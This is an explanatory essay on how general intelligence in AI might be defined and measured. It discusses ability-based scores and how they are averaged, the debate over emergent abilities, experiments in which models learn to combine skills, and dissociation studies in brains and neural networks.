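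The total depends heavily on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Planning counts for only one point in a hundred, and neither self-modelling nor tool use has its own category. The scoring also depends partly on judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to reach different totals.

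It is also unclear whether human categories suit machines. *Continual Learning*, an essay responding to the definition, says that the psychological theory describes which scores vary together but not why. In people, scores on the ten abilities rarely differ as much as they do in GPT-5. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort language models' scores into similar categories and failed, which is another reason for doubt.

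Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a different set of ten abilities for Google DeepMind. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the eight to work together. If a system scored well on all eight building blocks but badly on problem solving, it would probably have the parts but fail to combine them properly.

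Evaluators would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms. There is no overall score, so nobody has to decide how much memory is worth compared with vision. The profiles published with the proposal describe hypothetical systems, because Burnell and colleagues think several faculties, including learning and metacognition, still lack good tests.

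One of these hypothetical systems is above the human median on all ten faculties. This is a higher standard than being ordinary overall, because an ordinary person can still be below average at several things. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about one person in eleven is above the median on all ten.

The two schemes also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they care how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. They acknowledge that if the system has internet access, a memory test might measure its ability to search instead. They might give a model with a good notebook a respectable memory score, while Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the notebook as a contortion.

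Choosing a definition can therefore settle the answer before anyone tests a system. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but the others, including the ten-ability score and Chollet's definition, didn't. He did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

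### How an average can create a threshold

Even if everyone agreed on the abilities and the tests, they would still have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 90, which looks nearly complete, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores' product) and the minimum are both 0.

The table shows what happens as the tenth ability improves while the other nine stay at 100. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is stricter than the geometric mean but less strict than the minimum.

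| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a system scores 100 on nine of ten abilities and improves from 0 to 100 on the tenth. Each point of improvement adds a tenth of a point to the arithmetic mean, whereas the first point raises the geometric mean from 0 to 63 and the next 99 raise it by only 37. The same one-point improvement could therefore be reported as a sudden leap to general intelligence or as almost no change, depending on which mean is used.

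Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because a system can get a high score while completely lacking an ability that the others depend on. He treats all these averages as members of one family. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, becomes the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as *p* approaches negative infinity. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

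On this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one percentage point higher than the published 57%.) GPT-5 scores 50% when *p* is 0.5, 16% when *p* is 0, and about 0% when *p* is −0.5 or −1.

A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but GPT-5's is 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. The tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25, so GPT-5's zero for memory divides its score by four instead of reducing it to zero. With a floor of one thousandth, the geometric mean would be about 31%. The final measure is much less sensitive to this choice, and would still be about 22% with no floor.

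A more serious problem with strict averages is that they depend on how finely the abilities are divided. Nearly any ability will include a part that scores zero if it is divided finely enough. GPT-5 gets 60% for hearing because it transcribes speech well, although it scores zero for rhythm. When Fourati also takes geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's hearing score falls to almost zero and its score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%.

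Strict averages also treat every ability on the list as essential. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, so she would have scored zero on two of the ten abilities, and her geometric mean would have been zero. Yet she earned a university degree and wrote books. A strict average makes sense only for abilities that the others require, and we can't tell from the formula which ones those are.

As outside support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard language tasks. This is weak evidence because he compares each model with a different benchmark, and a percentage of puzzles solved isn't on the same scale as a percentage of human ability.

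He also imagines a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rises from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61%, while Fourati's measure would more than double, to about 55%. The choice of average cannot settle whether such a model would be slightly better or twice as good, because that depends on how much the added memory would improve it.

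### Whether memory is one gap among many

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the ten-ability score, and Laura Hiscott discuss this limitation in AI Frontiers, with substantial input from Hendrycks. They sort the advances AI still needs into three sizes: ordinary research, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" such as the pretrained transformer.

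They think ordinary research can close nearly every gap, because scores were already rising. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On a spatial memory test, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of questions on a factual recall test, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, which suggests the problem is solvable.

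Some gaps may also share a cause. Top models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text, so better vision might fix much of what looks like weak reasoning. Continual learning is the exception, and Khoja and Hiscott expect it to need a standard breakthrough, but probably not a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

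Others think the missing ability affects how useful all the others are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written notes.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* similarly argues that models do everything "in their first hour on the job". Someone who writes one part of a large program also learns how the rest of it works, and may eventually rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then forgets it, no agent builds up that understanding. Giving a model the full record of its work is expensive, and the model can't consolidate its memories or put them aside as people do.

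*Continual Learning* adds that a system can store facts without learning from them. A household robot with a good database could remember which plants it watered last week and still never get better at looking after plants. The essay also argues that nobody can forecast when AGI will arrive, because a score that has stayed at zero gives no trend to extrapolate.

The ten-ability table has a good counterexample to this last argument. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning too, but about two and a half years later GPT-5 scored 70% of the available marks. An ability can therefore go from nothing to fairly good without a paradigm shift. But the example also supports the essay, since nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's zero when the improvement would come.

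Some of the evidence in Second Thoughts is now out of date. The post cast doubt on whether models could learn new ideas from a few examples in a prompt, because they struggled with ARC-AGI puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the first version of those puzzles. The post also said that models could complete software tasks about two hours long. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is still far short of a project that takes months.

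How much continual learning matters probably depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose one assistant gets 2% faster every week, while another starts out 50% faster and never improves. The first overtakes the second in the 21st week. After two years, it works nearly eight times as fast as it did at the start and more than five times as fast as the other. In a job that lasts an afternoon, its ability to learn makes almost no difference, and an average of the other nine abilities would be a fair guide to how useful it is.

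So Patel could be right about long jobs even if continual learning is just one component that many kinds of work need. Better results on long projects wouldn't distinguish that possibility from a threshold. Stronger evidence for a threshold would be a model that gained continual learning and also became much better at short, unfamiliar tasks, where it has no time to learn on the job.

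## Training experiments on sudden abilities and combined skills

Training experiments can show things that comparisons between finished models can't. Researchers can train a family of models that differ only in size, or save copies of one model as it learns, to see which abilities improve and when. They can also teach a model two skills separately and test whether it can use them together.

As language models grow, their next-token prediction improves smoothly and predictably, but some of their other abilities seemed to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they had 13 billion parameters, and on four- and five-digit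 problems until they had 175 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Some ways of using models also worked only above a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. In one self-modelling method, a model proposes an answer and then judges whether that answer is true. This beat the more usual ways of measuring a model's confidence only in the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

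The jumps that Wei and colleagues list occur at sizes ranging from 40 million parameters, for one method of adding eight-digit numbers, to 540 billion, for a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. If one core ability had switched on, one might expect the jumps to occur at about the same size. The comparison is rough because the models came from different companies and were trained on different text. But even within the GPT-3 family, longer sums needed a larger model than shorter ones.

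The word-meaning test also gives a reason for caution about blaming a model's failure on a missing component. GPT-3 failed the test, and its developers suggested that its design or the way they had trained it might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and far more training, so the design was probably not the cause.

### When the scoring rule makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Take a task of *L* steps, such as writing the *L* digits of a sum, and suppose the model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happens at the other steps. As in the job with ten steps, the chances multiply, so the model gets all of them right with probability

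*p*ᴸ

The average number of mistakes, *L*(1 − *p*), falls linearly as *p* rises, while the chance of finishing the whole task rises nonlinearly.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Chance of finishing 5 steps | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 95% | 82% |

The model becomes able to do longer tasks later than shorter ones. If it gets a fraction *p* of steps right and mistakes are rare, it finishes half its attempts at a task of about 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps. That is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish half the time.

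The argument also requires *p* to rise smoothly as models grow. It should, because the loss, which falls predictably with model size, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from all-or-nothing to the number of token changes needed to correct each answer. Performance then improved smoothly with size. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the smaller models sometimes got whole answers right. A short test can easily miss these correct answers. The model in the top row of the table would score zero on nearly a third of 100-question tests, but would get about 115 questions right on a 10,000-question test.

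Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other gives a mark on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Under this second rule, a model whose probability for the correct option rises from 24% to 26% can go from no marks to full marks on a question. When the team rescored one family of models on the probabilities themselves, its jumps disappeared.

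The researchers also created sudden jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the errors fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a fixed limit, the larger networks seemed to have suddenly acquired an ability.

The formula is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, because a model's mistakes aren't independent. A model that knows the right method for 80% of problems and carries it out perfectly gets 80% of its steps right, and it finishes 80% of its 20-step tasks rather than the 1% expected if mistakes were independent. A model that checks its work can also repair an early mistake. The sharpest jumps should therefore occur where mistakes are independent and go uncorrected.

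Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because many of the jumps were on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to match exactly. The way multiple-choice tasks are scored explains some of these jumps, but not why a model's confidence in the right option starts to rise when it does. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists didn't think the mirage argument had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

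A system's usefulness depends on the task, not on how researchers choose to plot its results. For someone who needs a whole task done, the jump in ability is real. A payment won't arrive if even one of the 20 digits in the account number is wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure that task. Partial credit is fairer for a translated letter, since a reader with 19 of 20 sentences translated correctly has most of what she needs.

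*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues object to calling an ability unpredictable when another measure would have predicted it, not to all-or-nothing scoring itself. When another measure predicts a jump in all-or-nothing scores, the jump is a capability threshold that doesn't require a mechanistic threshold. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. That is true of a twenty-step task in the sense that it involves no new process, though the task's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates rather than their sum.

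### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At a loss of 2.2, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores regardless of size, so a small model with a lot of training did as well as a large one with less.

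On eight of the 12 sets, which included reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from the way the exams were scored. On both exams, they measured the probability that a model gave to the right option, which can rise by any amount. This probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, while a model that gives one wrong option 70% and the others 10% each scores 1.32. The second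 model could improve to 0.75 by spreading its probabilities evenly, without learning anything about the subject. Du and colleagues therefore didn't treat an improvement that ended at 0.75 as evidence of knowledge.

The threshold position predicts a shared threshold like this one for exams and arithmetic, but the example is limited. Eight of the twelve question sets had no threshold, and the other four covered only two kinds of test in two languages. Du and colleagues checked the scoring only on the exams. They marked the word problems on the final answer, so the *p*ᴸ effect could still explain the flat start in those scores. Scores also rose gradually after the threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that the four sets were just harder than the others. The threshold loss of 2.2 is not a universal constant, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

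*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found something similar in small transformers. The models had to resume a sequence they had seen earlier and then continue it, and they learned the second step first. Models of every size began to continue a sequence that had already resumed when their loss was a little above 0.1, but most could not resume one themselves until their loss fell to about 0.065. Each step had its own threshold, which fits the assembly position better than a single core.

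Researchers can also look for sudden changes inside the network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that sharp rises in accuracy can be artefacts, but still reports abrupt changes in internal measures. A smooth curve can hide such changes. If a test draws on a hundred skills and a model learns each one suddenly but at a different time, its average score will rise steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in scores is poor evidence for a new internal process, but they did not show that such processes never appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

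### Prerequisites that multiply

The *p*ᴸ argument is about repeating similar steps, but the same arithmetic applies when a task needs several different abilities at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in a small diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures.

Okawa and colleagues used pictures of a single shape, which could be a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Of the eight possible combinations, the training set of 5,000 pictures contained only four: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The training set therefore included triangles, blue shapes and small shapes, but no small blue triangles. The researchers then asked the model to generate a small blue triangle. They trained three simple classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size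 of the result, and multiplied the three probabilities to get a score.

The model learned rough shapes and sizes within about four passes through the training set. Colour took much longer, because most of the training pictures were red. After about 20 passes, the model could make blue shapes that differed in one property from something it had seen. Small blue triangles, which differ in two properties, kept coming out red until about the 40th pass, when the model suddenly began to make them correctly.

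An average would have hidden this, just as it can hide a missing ability in a breadth score. If the model is 95% reliable on shape and size but 10% on colour, the average of the three is 67%, while their product is 9%. The product is the better measure here because getting any one attribute wrong makes the whole output wrong, as when the model produces a red triangle instead of a blue one.

Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for the general case. Suppose a task needs *n* abilities, and a model that lacks one of them has a fixed chance *q* of learning it at each step of training. It never forgets an ability, and it learns each one independently. After *t* steps, the chance that it has learned a particular ability is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ, so the chance that it has learned all of them is

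(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ)ⁿ

The table shows what happens when *q* is 0.1.

| Training steps | One ability | Five abilities | Ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 12% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% | 27% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The model becomes able to do a task later if the task has more prerequisites, but not much later. It has an even chance of being able to do a task with ten prerequisites after 26 steps, one with 100 after 48 steps, and one with 1,000 after 70.

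Each new ability also adds many possible combinations at once. Ten abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and an eleventh adds ten more pairs and 45 more groups of three. If a model can combine abilities as soon as it has learned them, separate components can produce the rapid improvement on many unlike tasks that the threshold position predicts. A broad jump in scores would then support both positions equally. Such a jump could also happen each time the model learned a widely useful ability, not just once.

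In the formula, a model that has the abilities can combine them. Okawa and colleagues found that this isn't always true, even for coloured shapes. In another experiment, the training set included plenty of circles, but the only small shapes were triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because it had learned "small" and "triangle" as one thing. Further training on the missing combinations didn't fix the problem, and some of it made the model forget what it had learned before. The model learned size and shape as separate properties only if the original training pictures had varied them independently.

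Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. When they used photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, some combinations again appeared later than others, although the order was less tidy.

### Learning to combine

A language model can't learn every combination of functions by practicing each one. Twenty-five functions make 625 ordered pairs (counting a function followed by itself) and about 244 million sequences of six. A model that learned the functions separately, along with a general way of combining them, would avoid nearly all of that practice.

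In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested whether language models had learned such a method. They used multiplication, logic puzzles, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, because the number of connected steps in each is easy to vary. GPT-4 got 59% of its three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and almost none when the numbers were much longer. GPT-3, after extra training on multiplication, did very well at the lengths it had practised but badly at longer ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen instead of applying a procedure. The scores are out of date, since models have improved greatly at arithmetic. The study also didn't train the simple steps and the combinations separately, so it couldn't show whether the models failed at the steps or at combining them.

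Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did separate them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or removing some of them, and gave each function a meaningless name, such as "func_16". The functions could not have appeared in the model's earlier training.

In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, learned all the functions one at a time. Yuan and colleagues gave it the definitions while it produced worked answers. They then kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions and trained the model on what was left, so that it had to learn what each name meant. In the second stage, they trained it on combinations of some of the functions, such as func_2(func_16(*x*)), with the definitions hidden, and tested it on combinations of the others.

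They compared two training methods from the same starting point. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for each correct final answer. In rejection fine-tuning, the model also attempted the problems, but then learned to imitate only its correct answers, one token at a time.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
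| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If combining them took no further skill, it should have got about 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and 73% of threes right. It scored far below both figures, so it failed because it couldn't combine the functions, not because small mistakes added up.

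After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, though it had never practised with more than two. Its most common error was now a mistake in a single function, and it rarely misunderstood how the functions fitted together. It still combined functions imperfectly. Its 64% score on pairs implies about 80% reliability per function if errors are independent, which would give 51% on problems with three functions, but it solved only 27% of them.

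The new skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues took a model that had learned the game's basic skills but had never practised combining them. After the model learned to combine string functions, it solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

An assembly theorist could call combining one more component, which developers can train once and use with others, while a threshold theorist could call it the core ability and everything else content. The results fit the assembly view better, because the skill came in degrees, weakened with every extra function, and did not help a model that lacked the basic skills. But it was also more general than any of the functions it combined, like the managers and configurators in the theories of assembly.

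Yuan and colleagues conclude that both the composed problems and reinforcement learning were important. Later experiments support the first claim more clearly than the second. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results on similar string problems with four functions. A supervised warm-up on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Without the warm-up, accuracy with reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, even with twice as much training. So supervised training can teach a model to combine skills if the examples are good enough. Rejection fine-tuning may have done badly because it could use only the few problems the model had already solved.

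*Select and Improve* (2026) found an even stronger dependence on examples. Each problem was a chain of calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results on chains of three to five calculations after it had seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, even though the model could do every calculation separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

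The difference may come from where each model started. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could occasionally solve. Chains of three or more may have been too hard for the other model to solve even by luck. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, it will get a reward on fewer than two problems in a hundred. If so, learning short chains first would help a model learn longer ones.

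### Joining skills end to end, and merging them

In all these problems, the output of one skill is the input to the next. *Composition-RL* (2026) did the same with ordinary mathematics problems by making the answer to one problem a number in the next. On chains of three problems, a model with four billion parameters scored 69% after reinforcement learning on pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78%, compared with 58%. Practice at mathematics alone therefore doesn't account for the gain. The models also improved on standard tests, which contain no such chains.

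*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extended the string problems from simple chains of functions to branching ones, in which one function might need the results of two others. Reinforcement learning after supervised training again improved results on combinations the models had never seen.

Some problems need a closer kind of combination. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems in six fields, and trained models on separate skills before testing them together. In one example, the model practises finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the highest common factor of two polynomials:

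*x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4

The first polynomial is (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and the second is (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so their greatest common factor is *x*² + 1. To find it, the model has to extend the idea of a common factor to polynomials. It can't just solve one problem and use the result in another. Sun and colleagues chose combinations like this and excluded those that only apply one skill after another.

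Training made the models noticeably better at harder versions of the problems they had practised, but much less so at combinations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models struggled with combinations because they never trained on any, just as their own model failed after practising single functions. That may be right, but the two kinds of combination differ enough that there could be a second cause. Researchers could check by training a model on some of the merged problems in *OMEGA* and testing it on merged problems that use other skills. If it still failed, its difficulty would be with extending an idea to a new subject, an ability people often have in mind when they talk about general intelligence.

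Models may also fail to identify when a task requires combining skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple and combined tasks in the prompt, without changing their parameters. Success depended on whether the model identified the new task as a combination and matched each skill to the right step.

Whether parts combine by themselves therefore depends on what combining them involves. The picture generator only had to get three properties right at once, and it did so without special training as long as its training pictures had varied them separately. The language models had to keep the result of one step and use it in the next, and most needed training to do that. A little training on short combinations then helped with longer ones. Nobody has shown that the same training is enough when one skill has to change how another works.

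### From string functions to planning and tool use

The string problems leave out most of what makes planning difficult. The expression func_2(func_16(*x*)) specifies which functions to use and in what order, whereas someone moving a piano has to think of the options first. A model could solve every string problem and still be unable to work out how to start a task like moving a piano.

Countdown is a little closer, because the player has to choose the operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied which kinds of solution a model learns to find in this game. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 28, one solution is (7 − 3) × (5 + 2), which splits the work in half. Another is 7 × (5 − (3 − 2)), which nests each calculation inside the one to its left. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers and different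 solution shapes than they had seen in training. They learned the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right, like the second example.

One possible reason is that a model writes from left to right. To write "7 × (" with confidence, it must already have computed that the other three numbers can make 4, which requires planning on a small scale. If this explanation is right, combining skills and planning are partly different abilities, and the models got better at combining skills sooner than at planning.

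*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on separate skills often couldn't combine them, while models trained on combined tasks also improved at the separate skills. It suggests that the same applies to systems that check the weather, search a database and then update a calendar, where each result determines what to do next. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments used tasks about data structures, and tool use adds further difficulties. A string function gives the same output for the same input and never breaks, whereas a search engine can return the wrong page and a booking can fail after the system has paid for it.

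The toy experiments are good evidence that a model can have two skills but be unable to combine them, and that training can sometimes correct this. They are weak evidence about how much training a real assistant would need. In a better test, a model would learn to use each of a dozen tools separately and practice with some pairs. It would then do jobs that need three or four tools in combinations it had never tried, without being told which tools to use, and some of the tools would fail partway through.

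## Dissociation studies in brains and neural networks

The most direct way to test whether abilities are separable is to compare what a brain or neural network loses with what it keeps when part of it stops working. Unlike a correlation between different models' scores, this comparison is about abilities within one system.

If a brain injury ends one ability and spares another, that doesn't show that the lost ability has its own part of the brain, because both might draw on one resource. Suppose a healthy brain has 100 units of that resource, reading needs 70 and recognising faces needs 30. A woman whose stroke leaves her with 50 units will still recognise faces but will no longer be able to read.

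Another patient might read normally but not recognise his own wife. Differing amounts of a single resource couldn't explain both patients, because anyone with enough for reading would also have enough for recognising faces. Neurologists call this pair of results a double dissociation. It rules out the simplest kind of shared resource, but the two abilities may still have a lot in common, just as a kettle and a lamp can break separately but both need electricity.

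A double dissociation doesn't prove that each ability has its own part. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut showed this with a small neural network that produced the meanings of written words. Damage to one set of connections mainly affected abstract words, and damage to another mainly affected concrete ones, even though the network used both sets for both kinds of word.

### What patients lose and keep

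In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men had great difficulty with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog chased the boy". But they could tell 12 − 5 from 5 − 12 and do calculations with brackets, which also depend on order and structure.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed cases like these in *Nature* in 2024. Some people with severe aphasia can reason about causes or work out what someone else believes, while some people with good language have serious difficulty reasoning. They concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. However, most people with aphasia used language for decades before their injury, so their cases show that reasoning can continue without language, but not that it could have developed without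 it.

Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, depends on a network of brain regions. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues compared the brain scans and test results of 80 patients with damage in different places. The more damage a patient had to certain regions of the frontal and parietal lobes, the more fluid intelligence they had lost. Damage elsewhere mattered much less. Healthy people use these frontal and parietal regions for many kinds of difficult tasks, so neuroscientists call them the multiple-demand network.

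Some language areas lie close to this network, so damage to them might have explained the loss. Woolgar and colleagues tested that in 2018, again with 80 patients. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence but not lower verbal fluency, the number of words a person can list in a short time. Damage to the language areas predicted the opposite pattern, which makes this a double dissociation across a whole group of patients.

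*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* suggests that the multiple-demand network assembles the information needed for each step of a plan. Two findings would fit this idea. People with severe frontal damage can understand the rules of a task and still break them, a failure known as goal neglect. In the corresponding regions of monkeys' brains, neurons change what they respond to according to what each step of a task requires. If the idea is right, the network is a separate part of the brain whose job is integration.

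Researchers disagree about how much the loss of fluid intelligence explains the damage to other abilities. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of patients with frontal injuries, Parkinson's disease and dementia. The patients did badly at sorting cards by a changing rule, at verbal fluency, and at joining numbers and letters in alternating order. Once the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the patients did as well as healthy people on all three tasks, but they still had difficulty with multitasking.

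*The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports a less general loss. Its patients with frontal damage were 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people in fluid intelligence, but 1.30 below in verbal fluency. If fluency and fluid intelligence correlated at 0.5, a general loss of 0.46 would lower fluency by only about 0.23. The gap in fluency remained after adjustment. Patients with damage on the left were also less fluent than those with damage on the right, although their fluid intelligence was similar. So the frontal lobes probably contain specialised regions as well as the general network.

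This mixture may explain why some studies found no general loss. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, Daniel Tranel and colleagues found no link between frontal damage and scores on a standard test of visual patterns. Studies that group patients by lobe include frontal patients whose injuries missed the multiple-demand network. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* adds that many earlier studies relied on veterans with head wounds, which can cause widespread damage that a simple map of the wound leaves out. It also notes that some earlier studies used tests that don't measure fluid intelligence well.

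The human evidence supports separable abilities, but also a shared network that many of them need. Damage to this network affects many unlike tasks, roughly as the threshold position predicts. But patients lose fluid intelligence gradually as the damage increases, and they can keep most of their language. The network is therefore closer to a widely used component, as in Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, than to a property that a person either has or lacks.

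### Removing neurons from language models

Dissociation experiments are much easier to do in artificial networks than in people. Each artificial neuron produces a number, called its activation, and researchers can change that number, run any test, and then restore it. Yair Lakretz and colleagues did this with a small language model of an older type in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). Removing unit 776 made the model worse at choosing verbs for plural subjects, while removing unit 988 made it worse at choosing them for singular subjects. This is a clear double dissociation, although few people would call the singular and the plural separate mental faculties.

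Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during real sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in 18 language models and selected the units that responded most to sentences. Setting these units to zero badly damaged the models' language abilities, while doing the same to random units did not. The method also found units specialised for reasoning in some of the models, but not consistently.

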